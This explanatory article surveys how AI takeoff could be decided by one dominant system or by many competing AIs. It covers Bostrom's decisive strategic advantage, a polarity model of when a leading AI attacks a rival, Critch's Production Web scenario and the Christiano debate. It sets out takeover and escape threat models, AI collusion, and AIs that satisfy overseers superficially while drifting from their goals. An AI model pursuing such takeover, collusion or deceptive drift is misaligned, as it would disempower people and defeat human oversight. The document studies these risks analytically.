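# Multi-agent dynamics in an AI takeoff: whether many interacting AI systems decide the outcome before one gains control

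## AI takeoff with one powerful system or with many

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Several companies build AI at once and run many copies of each system, and the copies have begun to work with, for and against one another. The outcome of a takeoff might therefore depend on how these systems compete, fight and make deals before any one of them can take control. It might instead depend on one system getting ahead, as in the common picture of a single machine that outgrows its makers and everyone else.

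### Speed and lead

A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years. If a company had an AI as able as a good human researcher in January, and its successors outdid every research institute on Earth by June, that would be a fast takeoff lasting five months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, used different definitions. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries. Two people who both expect a slow takeoff may therefore expect quite different things.

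Bostrom modelled the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by further effort. At the point Bostrom calls crossover, the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, so the effort grows along with its ability. KatjaGrace (2014) remarked in *Superintelligence 7*, a later instalment of the reading group, that most of a project's improvement before crossover comes from outside it, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If one project pulls far ahead of the others, it will more likely do so after crossover.

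A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. History offers only rough examples. Commenters under KatjaGrace's post proposed the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, in which Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men, and the early American monopoly on atomic bombs. Others objected that the Spaniards were helped by epidemic disease and many local allies, and that the Soviet Union, which had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, might well have survived losing a few cities. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, a small group inside the United States would have found it hard to do the same. The advantage also depends on the strength of the opposition. According to the entry *Decisive strategic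 advantage* at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a technology that would have won its owner the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

How large is large enough? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, built a small model of this. A leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, the rival needs some time to prepare a defence, and the rival started later by some lag. The leader wins outright whenever

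attack time < lag + defence time

With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, and a modest spread around each, the leader wins almost surely. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence, its chance drops to about 0.3 per cent. These values are illustrations, not estimates. A lag of two weeks is enormous if an attack takes a day to prepare, but trivial if an attack takes a year and defences are quick. The length of the takeoff drops out of the inequality because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs.

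### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. The United Nations does not, because its stronger members can defy it.

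An outcome is unipolar if one agent holds decisive power, such as one company's AI controlling the whole world. It is multipolar if several agents with different aims hold that power, such as an American and a Chinese AI that could each ruin the other but not prevail. Definitions vary. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only superintelligent AIs, and ask whether one or several of them will shape the future. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a looser definition that includes any scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world. This covers worlds where humans stay in charge and AIs remain tools, so an argument that multipolar outcomes are likely in this looser sense may not show that they are likely in the stricter one.

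### Models, copies and swarms

The phrase "an AI" is also imprecise, since it can mean a model, an instance, an agent or a swarm. A model is a trained system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a model that serves ten thousand customers at once may run as thousands of instances. An agent is an instance that uses tools to pursue a goal, such as one that books a flight with a browser and a credit card. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, tends to reserve "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and notes that the boundary is not always clear. A swarm is a large group of agents, often copies of one model, that exchange messages while they work. For example, five hundred copies might search a company's software for security holes and post their findings to a shared board.

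Training a leading model is expensive but copying it is cheap, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Hammond and colleagues argue that this alone makes groups of agents central to any AI that transforms society. Even in a takeoff that one model wins outright, many copies of that model would be running, and it is not obvious when they should count as a single actor.

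### The counting problem

A thousand copies of one model that work on the same project without conflict behave, for most purposes, like one actor that can do a thousand tasks at once. But if a company rents out copies of a single model, and one copy bargains for a buyer while another bargains for the seller, the two copies are opponents even though they have the same owner and the same weights (the numbers that training fixes).

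Recent papers count AI systems differently because they have different purposes. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) studies AI systems that add to their own number, so it counts active systems, regardless of the machines or processes they run on. A controller and its subagents count as one system when they act as one. A system joins the population once it can help add others. One way it can join is by being recruited by an agent that is already running. The paper's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

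Liability requires a different rule for counting agents. A court has to know which agent did the damage, so *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. In its hypothetical example, an agent starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. The seventeen count as one agent if their beliefs and desires are coherent as a group. Copying complicates this. A developer can copy the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and afterwards no obvious fact determines which copy is the original. No one can yet read beliefs from the weights with much confidence, so an observer must infer them from behaviour.

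*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers adding up computation instead of counting individual systems, because systems can move between machines and split, and one machine can run several models. This avoids having to decide what counts as one system, but it does little to settle disputes about conflict between systems, since the total can be the same whether they cooperate or fight.

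Writers on AI takeoff have used "multipolar" in two senses, and some of their apparent disagreements about the future are disagreements about the word. In one sense, a situation is multipolar if its agents' values differ by more than a trivial amount. In the other, it is multipolar only if serious conflict, or a serious failure to cooperate, is a real possibility. The argument for the first definition is an analogy with humans, who have much the same brain and fairly similar upbringings but still differ a good deal in what they value. Small differences in training data or in the random part of training might make AIs' values differ in the same way. The argument for the second is that people ask whether a takeoff will be multipolar because they are concerned about conflict. If several AIs with slightly different values would never fight, little is gained by calling the situation multipolar.

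The forecast depends on which definition of "multipolar" is used. Someone who expects a single AI, or a family of like-minded copies, to come out ahead can accept that a takeoff will probably be multipolar if that means AIs with different values, but not if it means AIs in real conflict. The forecast then depends largely on homogeneity, the researchers' term for how alike the powerful AIs are in training, design and aims.

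| Case | Actors, counted by model | Counted by aims | Counted by real chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies of one model on one project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of one model, bargaining for a buyer and a seller | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two companies' AIs with different values, under an agreement that neither can break | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two companies' AIs with the same values | 2 | 1 | 1 |

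No column is entirely right, because the count also depends on the level at which one looks. The United States acts as a single actor in diplomacy but contains some 330 million people with their own values. Bostrom's singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, and it could even arise without a ruler if all advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same values. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. The best approach to predicting a takeoff seems to be to count a group as one actor if it acts as one when the stakes are high, although nobody may know which groups will do so until then.

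### How groups of agents fail

The two AIs in the table's last row can still interfere with each other even though they have the same values. Hammond and colleagues sort group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives coincide.

Agents miscoordinate when they share an aim but fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, further training on how drivers should let an emergency vehicle through. One copy learned the American practice of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers deliberately trained the copies on conflicting rules, so the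 result shows that a shared aim is not enough, but it can't be used to estimate how often real agents would miscoordinate.

Conflict here means any outcome, among agents whose aims partly differ, that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This includes war, but also overfishing a shared lake until no fish are left. In a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even with the best of the fifteen models they tested, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. The agents overused the resource without attacking one another, and when one began to take too much, others often followed.

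Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers, and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition. An algorithm can learn that high prices are profitable without being instructed to collude. The evidence for collusion here is the higher margins, since no one observed an agreement directly. These programs were also far simpler than current AI agents.

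Conflict and collusion would probably matter more in a takeoff than miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AIs get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and greater ability may make things worse.

### Two questions and five views

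Interaction among AIs can change the future without changing what happens to humans. Suppose two AIs, neither with any regard for people, fight for control of the world's industry. The war decides which of them shapes the next thousand years, but humans lose either way. Rivalry can also harm people without affecting which AI ends up in control. If one AI is certain to win but a weaker rival holds out for a year, millions of people could die in fighting that would not have happened without the rival.

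Most of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper concerns how likely one superintelligence is compared with several, and a separate part concerns which would be safer. Safety depends partly on alignment (whether an AI reliably pursues what its developers or users intend) and partly on how often the AIs would fight. They tentatively judge several to be safer. They add that readers who think one would be safer can reverse each of their recommendations, and that readers who think the number doesn't affect safety may find the recommendations of little use.

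Five views run through the debate. They answer different mixtures of the two questions, and a person can hold more than one.

1. One system gains control before interaction matters, since, as Bostrom argued, an agency with a decisive lead could use it to keep the others from catching up.
2. Competition among AIs decides the outcome, through selection pressure: a competitive setting tends to keep and multiply the agents that gain most resources, whatever they value.
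3. Powerful AIs would act together, even with different aims, and leave humans out of the bargain.
4. Rivalry among AIs protects humans, who could find allies among them or benefit from the checks they place on one another.
5. Human irrelevance makes the number of AIs secondary, because once AIs, companies and governments no longer need human work, consent or defence, people could lose their influence under one AI or under many, perhaps by the small steps known as gradual disempowerment.

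## The view that one system gains control before interaction matters

Bostrom made the best-known case for this view in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He argued that a modest head start could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, because an AI's progress accelerates as it improves itself. An AI with that advantage would probably use it to stop rivals from arising. If he is right, most of the bargaining and fighting among AIs would never happen, because no second AI would be strong enough to take part.

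### How a head start becomes a decisive lead

Bostrom began by comparing when the United States and the Soviet Union reached six strategic technologies, to gauge how far apart rival projects usually are. The gaps ran from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. If AI projects are spaced like this, a takeoff that lasts days or weeks will end before the second project starts its own, while several projects will go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasts decades. The outcome is harder to predict for takeoffs of intermediate length, where self-improvement matters most to the argument.

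One project might dominate even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and an AI needs nine months to get from human level to crossover, where it begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, when the follower is still three months short of crossover. The lag is still six months, but the difference in ability is now enormous.

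This follows from Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. If an AI supplies all the effort itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows exponentially. A leader with a six-month lead is then twice as able as its follower if ability doubles every six months, and 64 times as able if it doubles every month. Growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. In one of Bostrom's examples, ability doubles every 18 months before crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of crossover. The formula gives infinite ability at 18 months, which is physically impossible, and Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration.

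Bostrom accepted that followers usually narrow gaps by copying leaders, but he thought this might work less well with AI. A follower that is too far behind may lack the tools to use the leader's discoveries, and an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire. Even a follower that watches the leader closely might need months to switch to a better method. A commenter on KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter asked why a government with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the code might not suit the government's computers, and that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost. These problems look likely to delay a rich government by weeks rather than months, so this step of the argument seems to need a leader that can keep its code secret.

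### Why an AI might be less inhibited than a government

A project with a decisive advantage might decline to use it. The United States became the only nuclear power in 1945, and some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike to preserve its monopoly. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, and the American monopoly ended in 1949.

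Bostrom listed several things that hold human organisations back from seizing control, and doubted that they would hold back an AI. One is that people value extra resources less the more they have. A state, for example, would not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would take such a bet once the odds were slightly in its favour. People also obey moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, and they hesitate because revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries. An AI might have no such rules, and a superintelligence might foresee the results of a takeover well enough not to hesitate.

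Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI has no factions, so it doesn't face this problem.

The last restraint is the harm that conquest would cause. Conquering the world with atomic bombs would have killed vast numbers of people, but a country with a large enough technological lead might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm. Walker's article *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws heavily on Bostrom's chapter, describes a hypothetical digital Baruch plan in which the leading nation persuades the others to give up their AI for the sake of global unity.

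These reasons show only that an AI could lack human inhibitions. Developers might build an AI that has limited wants or obeys strict rules. The point about conspirators also depends on the leading system's many copies acting as one. If their aims differed even slightly, each might fear being shut out by the others.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether explosive growth would happen within one project. Yudkowsky thought it could, mainly because an AI that can improve its own intelligence gets better at making the next improvement, so the gains compound inside one system without passing through the wider economy. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could build cities and rockets.

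Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy. He thought progress comes mostly from many small improvements that different firms discover and then sell to or copy from one another, so no project can outgrow all the others combined. According to KatjaGrace, he thought the disagreement was about whether AI has "architectural" innovations, meaning single design changes with a very large effect. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and he thought "getting lots of detail right" mattered far more.

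Neither man's evidence settles the question. Hanson's experience was with systems that could not redesign themselves, so it is little evidence of what would happen once a system could. Yudkowsky's evolutionary example is a single case, and an important difference from a race between companies is that a company may be able to copy its rival's software, whereas chimpanzees could not copy the human brain.

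Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put a number on the difficulty in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is worth more the more widely people use it. (The multiple depends on the budget. A project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a 100-fold rise to reach the same output.)

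A commenter objected that the project wouldn't need half the world's economy, since control of the main armies might be enough, or an ability to steal faster than others produce. Christiano answered that governments would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets than let it rob everyone else. But he allowed that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. KatjaGrace added that AI could exceed all of humanity in ability without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different customers controlled its copies.

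AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay by Kokotajlo (2019), addressed the claim that no project could out-innovate everyone else combined. Kokotajlo conceded that no nation did so in the Industrial Revolution, when there were always at least a few leading nations to keep one another in check. He replied that a superintelligence could have more innovative power than the rest of the world, and that an intelligence explosion might produce one. This reply counters the objection that a single winner is impossible, but it does less to show how likely one is, since the sceptics doubt that only one project would have an intelligence explosion.

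### When the polarity model gives one winner

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, the leader wins if attack time < lag + defence time. This holds whenever a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, even with almost no lag, and whenever the lag is longer than the attack time, however quickly the rival can defend. They give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks. This person might put 92 per cent on the cases that guarantee a single winner. The true chance of a single winner would be at least that high, because the leader could also win some of the remaining cases.

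The length of the takeoff drops out of the inequality, so the leader's rate of improvement does not affect the result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this conflicts with Bostrom's year-long example, where acceleration near the end gave the leader its advantage. The conflict arises because in their model a completed defence always holds, however able the attacker. If relative ability affected an attack's chance of success, the shape of the takeoff would matter again. Bostrom's view seems more plausible, since a superintelligence could presumably break some defences that a much weaker system had completed.

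The model represents the defender's strength as defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attackers in cyberwarfare have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has a hundred security holes and each side has found one at random, there is a one in a hundred chance that the defender has closed the hole the attacker found. A defender that can find and close nearly all the holes is much safer, so heavy investment may shift the advantage towards the defender. The lag between projects is shorter when there are more of them, and it also depends on whether ability grows smoothly or in unpredictable jumps.

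A leader that could win might still not attack. In a fuller version of the model, it attacks if

p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking

where p is its own estimate of its chance of winning. Take made-up values of 100 for victory, 40 for leaving the rival alone and 20 for a failed attack. The leader then attacks if p is above 25 per cent. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth −200, p must be above 80 per cent. If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of victory is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

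More rivals make a single winner less likely. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals has only a 35 per cent chance of beating them all, if the contests are independent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because a stronger system might strike while the AI is still preparing its own attack.

The model leaves out bargaining, which is a large omission. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this omission by arguing that AIs may hide their strength, and that a leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway. If AIs could bind themselves to their promises, several might survive even if one was strong enough to win.

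### Objections and replies

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), objects that a lead may not bring control. An AI with several goals might find that taking over the world is not the best way to serve them. A breakthrough also takes time to turn into power. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. During such a delay, a rival needs only enough strength to resist, and Wu argues that gaining this usually takes less time than gaining enough to dominate.

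In the model's terms, Wu expects attack time to exceed the lag plus the defence time. That may be right for nuclear deterrence, where a rival can protect itself with a small arsenal that survives a first strike, but wrong for computer networks, where a defender has to find the security hole the attacker will use. Wu's historical cases are a reason not to treat a single winner as certain, though Bostrom didn't claim that one was certain.

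Another objection is that research gets harder as it goes on. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues argued in 2017 that, across the economy, each advance takes more research than the last. Results in computer science also suggest that many problems become rapidly harder as they grow. Bostrom replied that a takeoff can still be fast, with ability accelerating, if the effort put into improvement grows faster than the difficulty.

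A leading AI's advantage over its rivals depends on how the difficulty of further improvement changes as AIs become more able. If difficulty rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the extra effort a more able AI can apply, and ability grows by a fixed amount, say one unit a month. A leader six months ahead is then twice as able as its follower when their levels are 12 and 6, but only 11 per cent more able when they reach 60 and 54. If difficulty stayed constant, the leader would keep the same proportional advantage, and if difficulty fell, its advantage would grow. Diminishing returns might therefore defeat Bostrom's argument even if AIs end up vastly more able than people.

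Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any particular level of ability is decisive. An AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that the winner may need many weapons, which robots cannot yet build quickly. Rivals could also shorten the lag by stealing the leader's model, or attack its data centres if they expected to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AI might help the leader defend against theft, and that rivals might not dare to attack. Theft seems the more serious threat to a single winner, at least before crossover, because it gives the follower the leader's current system at once. The follower would still need enough computers and skill to keep improving it.

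Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last objection is that a company or government holds a decisive advantage only while it controls its own AI. An intelligence explosion would make control harder to keep, since developers would have less time to test each new system before the next one replaced it. This is a strong argument against a government racing to dominate the world, but a weaker one against Bostrom. If the leading AI escapes its makers and defeats everyone else, the makers lose their advantage, but the AI is still a singleton. The objection counts against a single winner only if the loss of control takes another form, such as a general collapse or a gradual transfer of power to many competing AIs.

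## The view that competition among AIs decides the outcome

On this view, if no project gets far enough ahead to stop the others, competition among AIs decides what the future looks like. Anywhere from several to several thousand AIs would keep competing for customers, computers, land and energy, and those that gained the most would grow faster than the rest. The winners might be systems that nobody would have chosen, and humans could lose everything without any AI having planned it.

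AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published the best-known version of the argument in March 2021. His post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause.

### The Production Web

The main story begins when researchers publish a method that combines planning with an understanding of language. Competing software companies use it to build assistants that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the assistants can direct staff without them, and can even settle quarrels between employees. Companies that automate heavily act faster, so those that don't automate fall behind. Before long the software has replaced managers in nearly every industry, including some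 chief executives.

The mostly automated companies begin to trade with one another because they can negotiate far more deals than companies run by people. The trade covers materials, property, construction and utilities, and includes new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. These companies form the production web, which can operate without input from other companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous payouts.

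For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies make deals too quickly for human banks to handle, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records that would help them understand what is going on. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people or only keep them content. The courts are little help, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and consumers have more goods at lower prices than ever.

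By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims don't include human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to keep humans content, so less and less of their output benefits humans. They gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until no humans can survive.

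No one in the story decides to kill anyone. Each company automates because its rivals do, and a company that refused would lose its business without slowing the others down much.

### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. A process is robust if it keeps going after something disturbs it, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter which agent does which part. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, and someone else may be in front five minutes later. If you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, you might find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

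Critch retells the Production Web story in two other versions, both ending in extinction, to bring out the features that stay the same. In one, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the other, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

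Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained it in terms of roles. Commenting as tkgilbert, he wrote that the structure of a market explains such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms does. To predict the outcome, one would ask whether the market has monopolies, whether it has unions, and whether its regulators are likely to end up serving the industry.

Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on track. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whatever the cause. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure, which favors faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by humans. It works equally well whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

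In a quick version of this process, which takes about a year and a half, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build businesses that consist entirely of code. Five of these businesses exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They become popular by building free houses, and early in the second year they persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three of them then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch accepts that a single AI could do the same thing, but he thinks several AIs are more likely to, because competition selects for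 whoever produces fastest.

War can follow the same pattern. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch for an attack and threaten each other with annihilation. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, officials read its warnings and have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Better detectors would make a false alarm less likely, but as long as the countries relied on this threat, one mistake could still trigger retaliation.

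There are two ways to intervene in such a process. One is to make sure each AI has a strong enough preference against harming or sidelining humans. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and give companies more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but says more work is needed to establish how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

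The retellings illustrate an agent-agnostic process clearly, but they are weak evidence that the real economy works this way, since Critch chose how each of them ends. One commenter objected that almost all the stories assume businesses will make the most efficient change. In practice, large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. Critch himself cites research on industries in which competition has raised safety standards. Whether competition raises or lowers safety therefore depends on what customers, insurers and regulators reward, which could differ a great deal between, say, aviation and online advertising.

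### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano asked in the comments why any company in the story would try to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want food and breathable air. Competition may force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine what they eventually do with the wealth. Christiano added that the same argument seems to apply to people trading with one another, and most of what people make to get ahead does end up as things people want.

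Christiano then asked what the AI running such a company would be thinking as the company stopped benefiting humans. Aligned AIs may have handed over to misaligned ones, in which case the problem is ordinary misalignment and the number of AIs is incidental. If instead the AI wanted to help people but would have lost out to competitors by doing so, he wanted to know exactly what it was giving up, and why it couldn't gather resources just as fast while still listening to its shareholders about how to use them. An aligned AI could also explain to its board where things were heading. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity.

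The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a similar objection, but she allowed that having many AIs could raise other problems. AIs serving different users might overuse a shared resource. Aligned AIs might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in operation, in which case they would have to be aligned with almost no loss of ability.

An AI "aligned with its shareholders" would also have to do more than raise the share price. As another commenter noted, a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by destroying a rival in which they also own shares. An AI that perfectly maximized its company's share price could therefore harm every shareholder.

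### Critch's answer

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound. He noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. A system with a 99.99 per cent chance of making each decision well similarly has almost no chance of making a million good decisions in a row. The comparison assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way, so the outcome depends heavily on how often people check for them.

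Critch expected competition to reduce the checking. In his fuller account, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which keeps it closer to what the board wants. The board comes to see the meetings as slow and bureaucratic and tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may get in the way of one. The companies agree on simple things such as production, but not on complicated ones such as protecting human values. Critch accepted that this is a failure of bargaining and said he should have made that clearer in the post.

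Christiano was not persuaded by this defense of the story. He thought an AI was clearly misaligned if it kept its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wanted, or if it behaved well only when someone could check. He thought the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems were misaligned in these ways.

A third commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different kinds of check. If a small team could bring the AI back into line in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and the problem was the pressure to skip even that work. But if the check took a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned, as Christiano claimed. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as AIs became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy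 but become too slow for a competitive company.

Another commenter proposed an example closer to what Critch needed. Two AIs each give 90 per cent of their weight to human values and 10 per cent to control of resources. Training has taught them to settle into an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither AI can do better by changing only its own. If the only equilibrium is an all-out contest for resources that ruins the Earth, then two nearly aligned AIs cause a disaster. The commenter doubted that very able AIs would fail like this, because AIs that bargained badly would also be bad at acquiring resources. The commenter also argued that an AI that chose its plans by whether people would approve of them wouldn't start such a contest.

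Christiano has the better case on the Production Web as Critch wrote it. The post describes the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had tuned for productive business, which describes misaligned systems. But Critch's account of the boards explains why owners would keep using an AI they had stopped supervising, which Christiano's objection does not explain. If that account is right, competition and misalignment are both necessary to the story. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, said much the same when he called competitive pressure the main reason people would give inadequately aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

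### Whether governments would step in

Shulman also thought the story underestimated governments. In 2021 the United States and China together produced more than a quarter of the world's output and controlled an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. Both regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching disaster, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were going to die. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown. Shulman compared their motives to those that have prevented nuclear war, which are much stronger than the motives for cutting carbon emissions. He made an exception for the case where tiny firms or countries could match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

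Critch expected the danger to grow gradually, with no single step alarming enough to make governments negotiate. He imagined two cultures, East and West, that both want to preserve human values. A faction in the East cares only about efficiency, and its fully automated companies make the East more productive. By the time the East threatens the West, the faction is too powerful for eastern leaders to suppress, so the West lets a similar faction grow. In this version, the AIs are aligned with their users, but the users don't care whether humanity survives.

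Christiano asked why the efficient faction would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain more influence later. Critch thought the easiest way for them to do so would often be to copy the faction or invest in it. He added that groups with simple, shared aims may cooperate better than groups with complicated ones. Christiano doubted this applied to competing companies. An American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese manufacturers would lose out to one that sold them, so he saw no reason why the two countries' industries should cooperate better than the two countries. Critch replied that very fast negotiators might find deals that benefit both sides, such as charging each other lower prices. This seems possible, but it doesn't explain why AIs working for human welfare couldn't make the same deals.

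Critch and Christiano ended up agreeing that better alignment would make the Production Web less likely and that better cooperation would help people deal with misalignment. They still disagreed about the cost of preserving human values once individual AIs are aligned, which Christiano thought was extremely low and Critch expected coordination failures to make high. Critch thought extra research would do most good if it studied how AI-assisted companies and countries could bargain and govern one another, whereas several of his critics expected aligned AIs to work much of that out for themselves. In the same discussion, Critch estimated, without giving a calculation, at least a 10 per cent chance of a race between cultures that gradually gives up control and ends in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

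### What it costs to value anything but growth

Christiano's claim about cost is easier to judge with numbers. Imagine two groups of AIs that start with equal wealth and earn a return of 30 per cent a year. One reinvests all its income. The other reinvests 90 per cent and spends the rest on something it values, such as human welfare. Each group's wealth after t years is

starting wealth × (1 + 0.3 × share of income reinvested)^t

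The first group therefore grows by 30 per cent a year and the second by 27 per cent. After 30 years the first is about twice the size of the second, and after 100 years it is about ten times the size. If the two compete for the same land or fight a war, the second group is likely to lose.

The result depends heavily on how much the second group spends:

| Share of income spent | Size after 30 years, compared with a group that spends nothing | Size after 100 years |
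|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 93 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 98 per cent |

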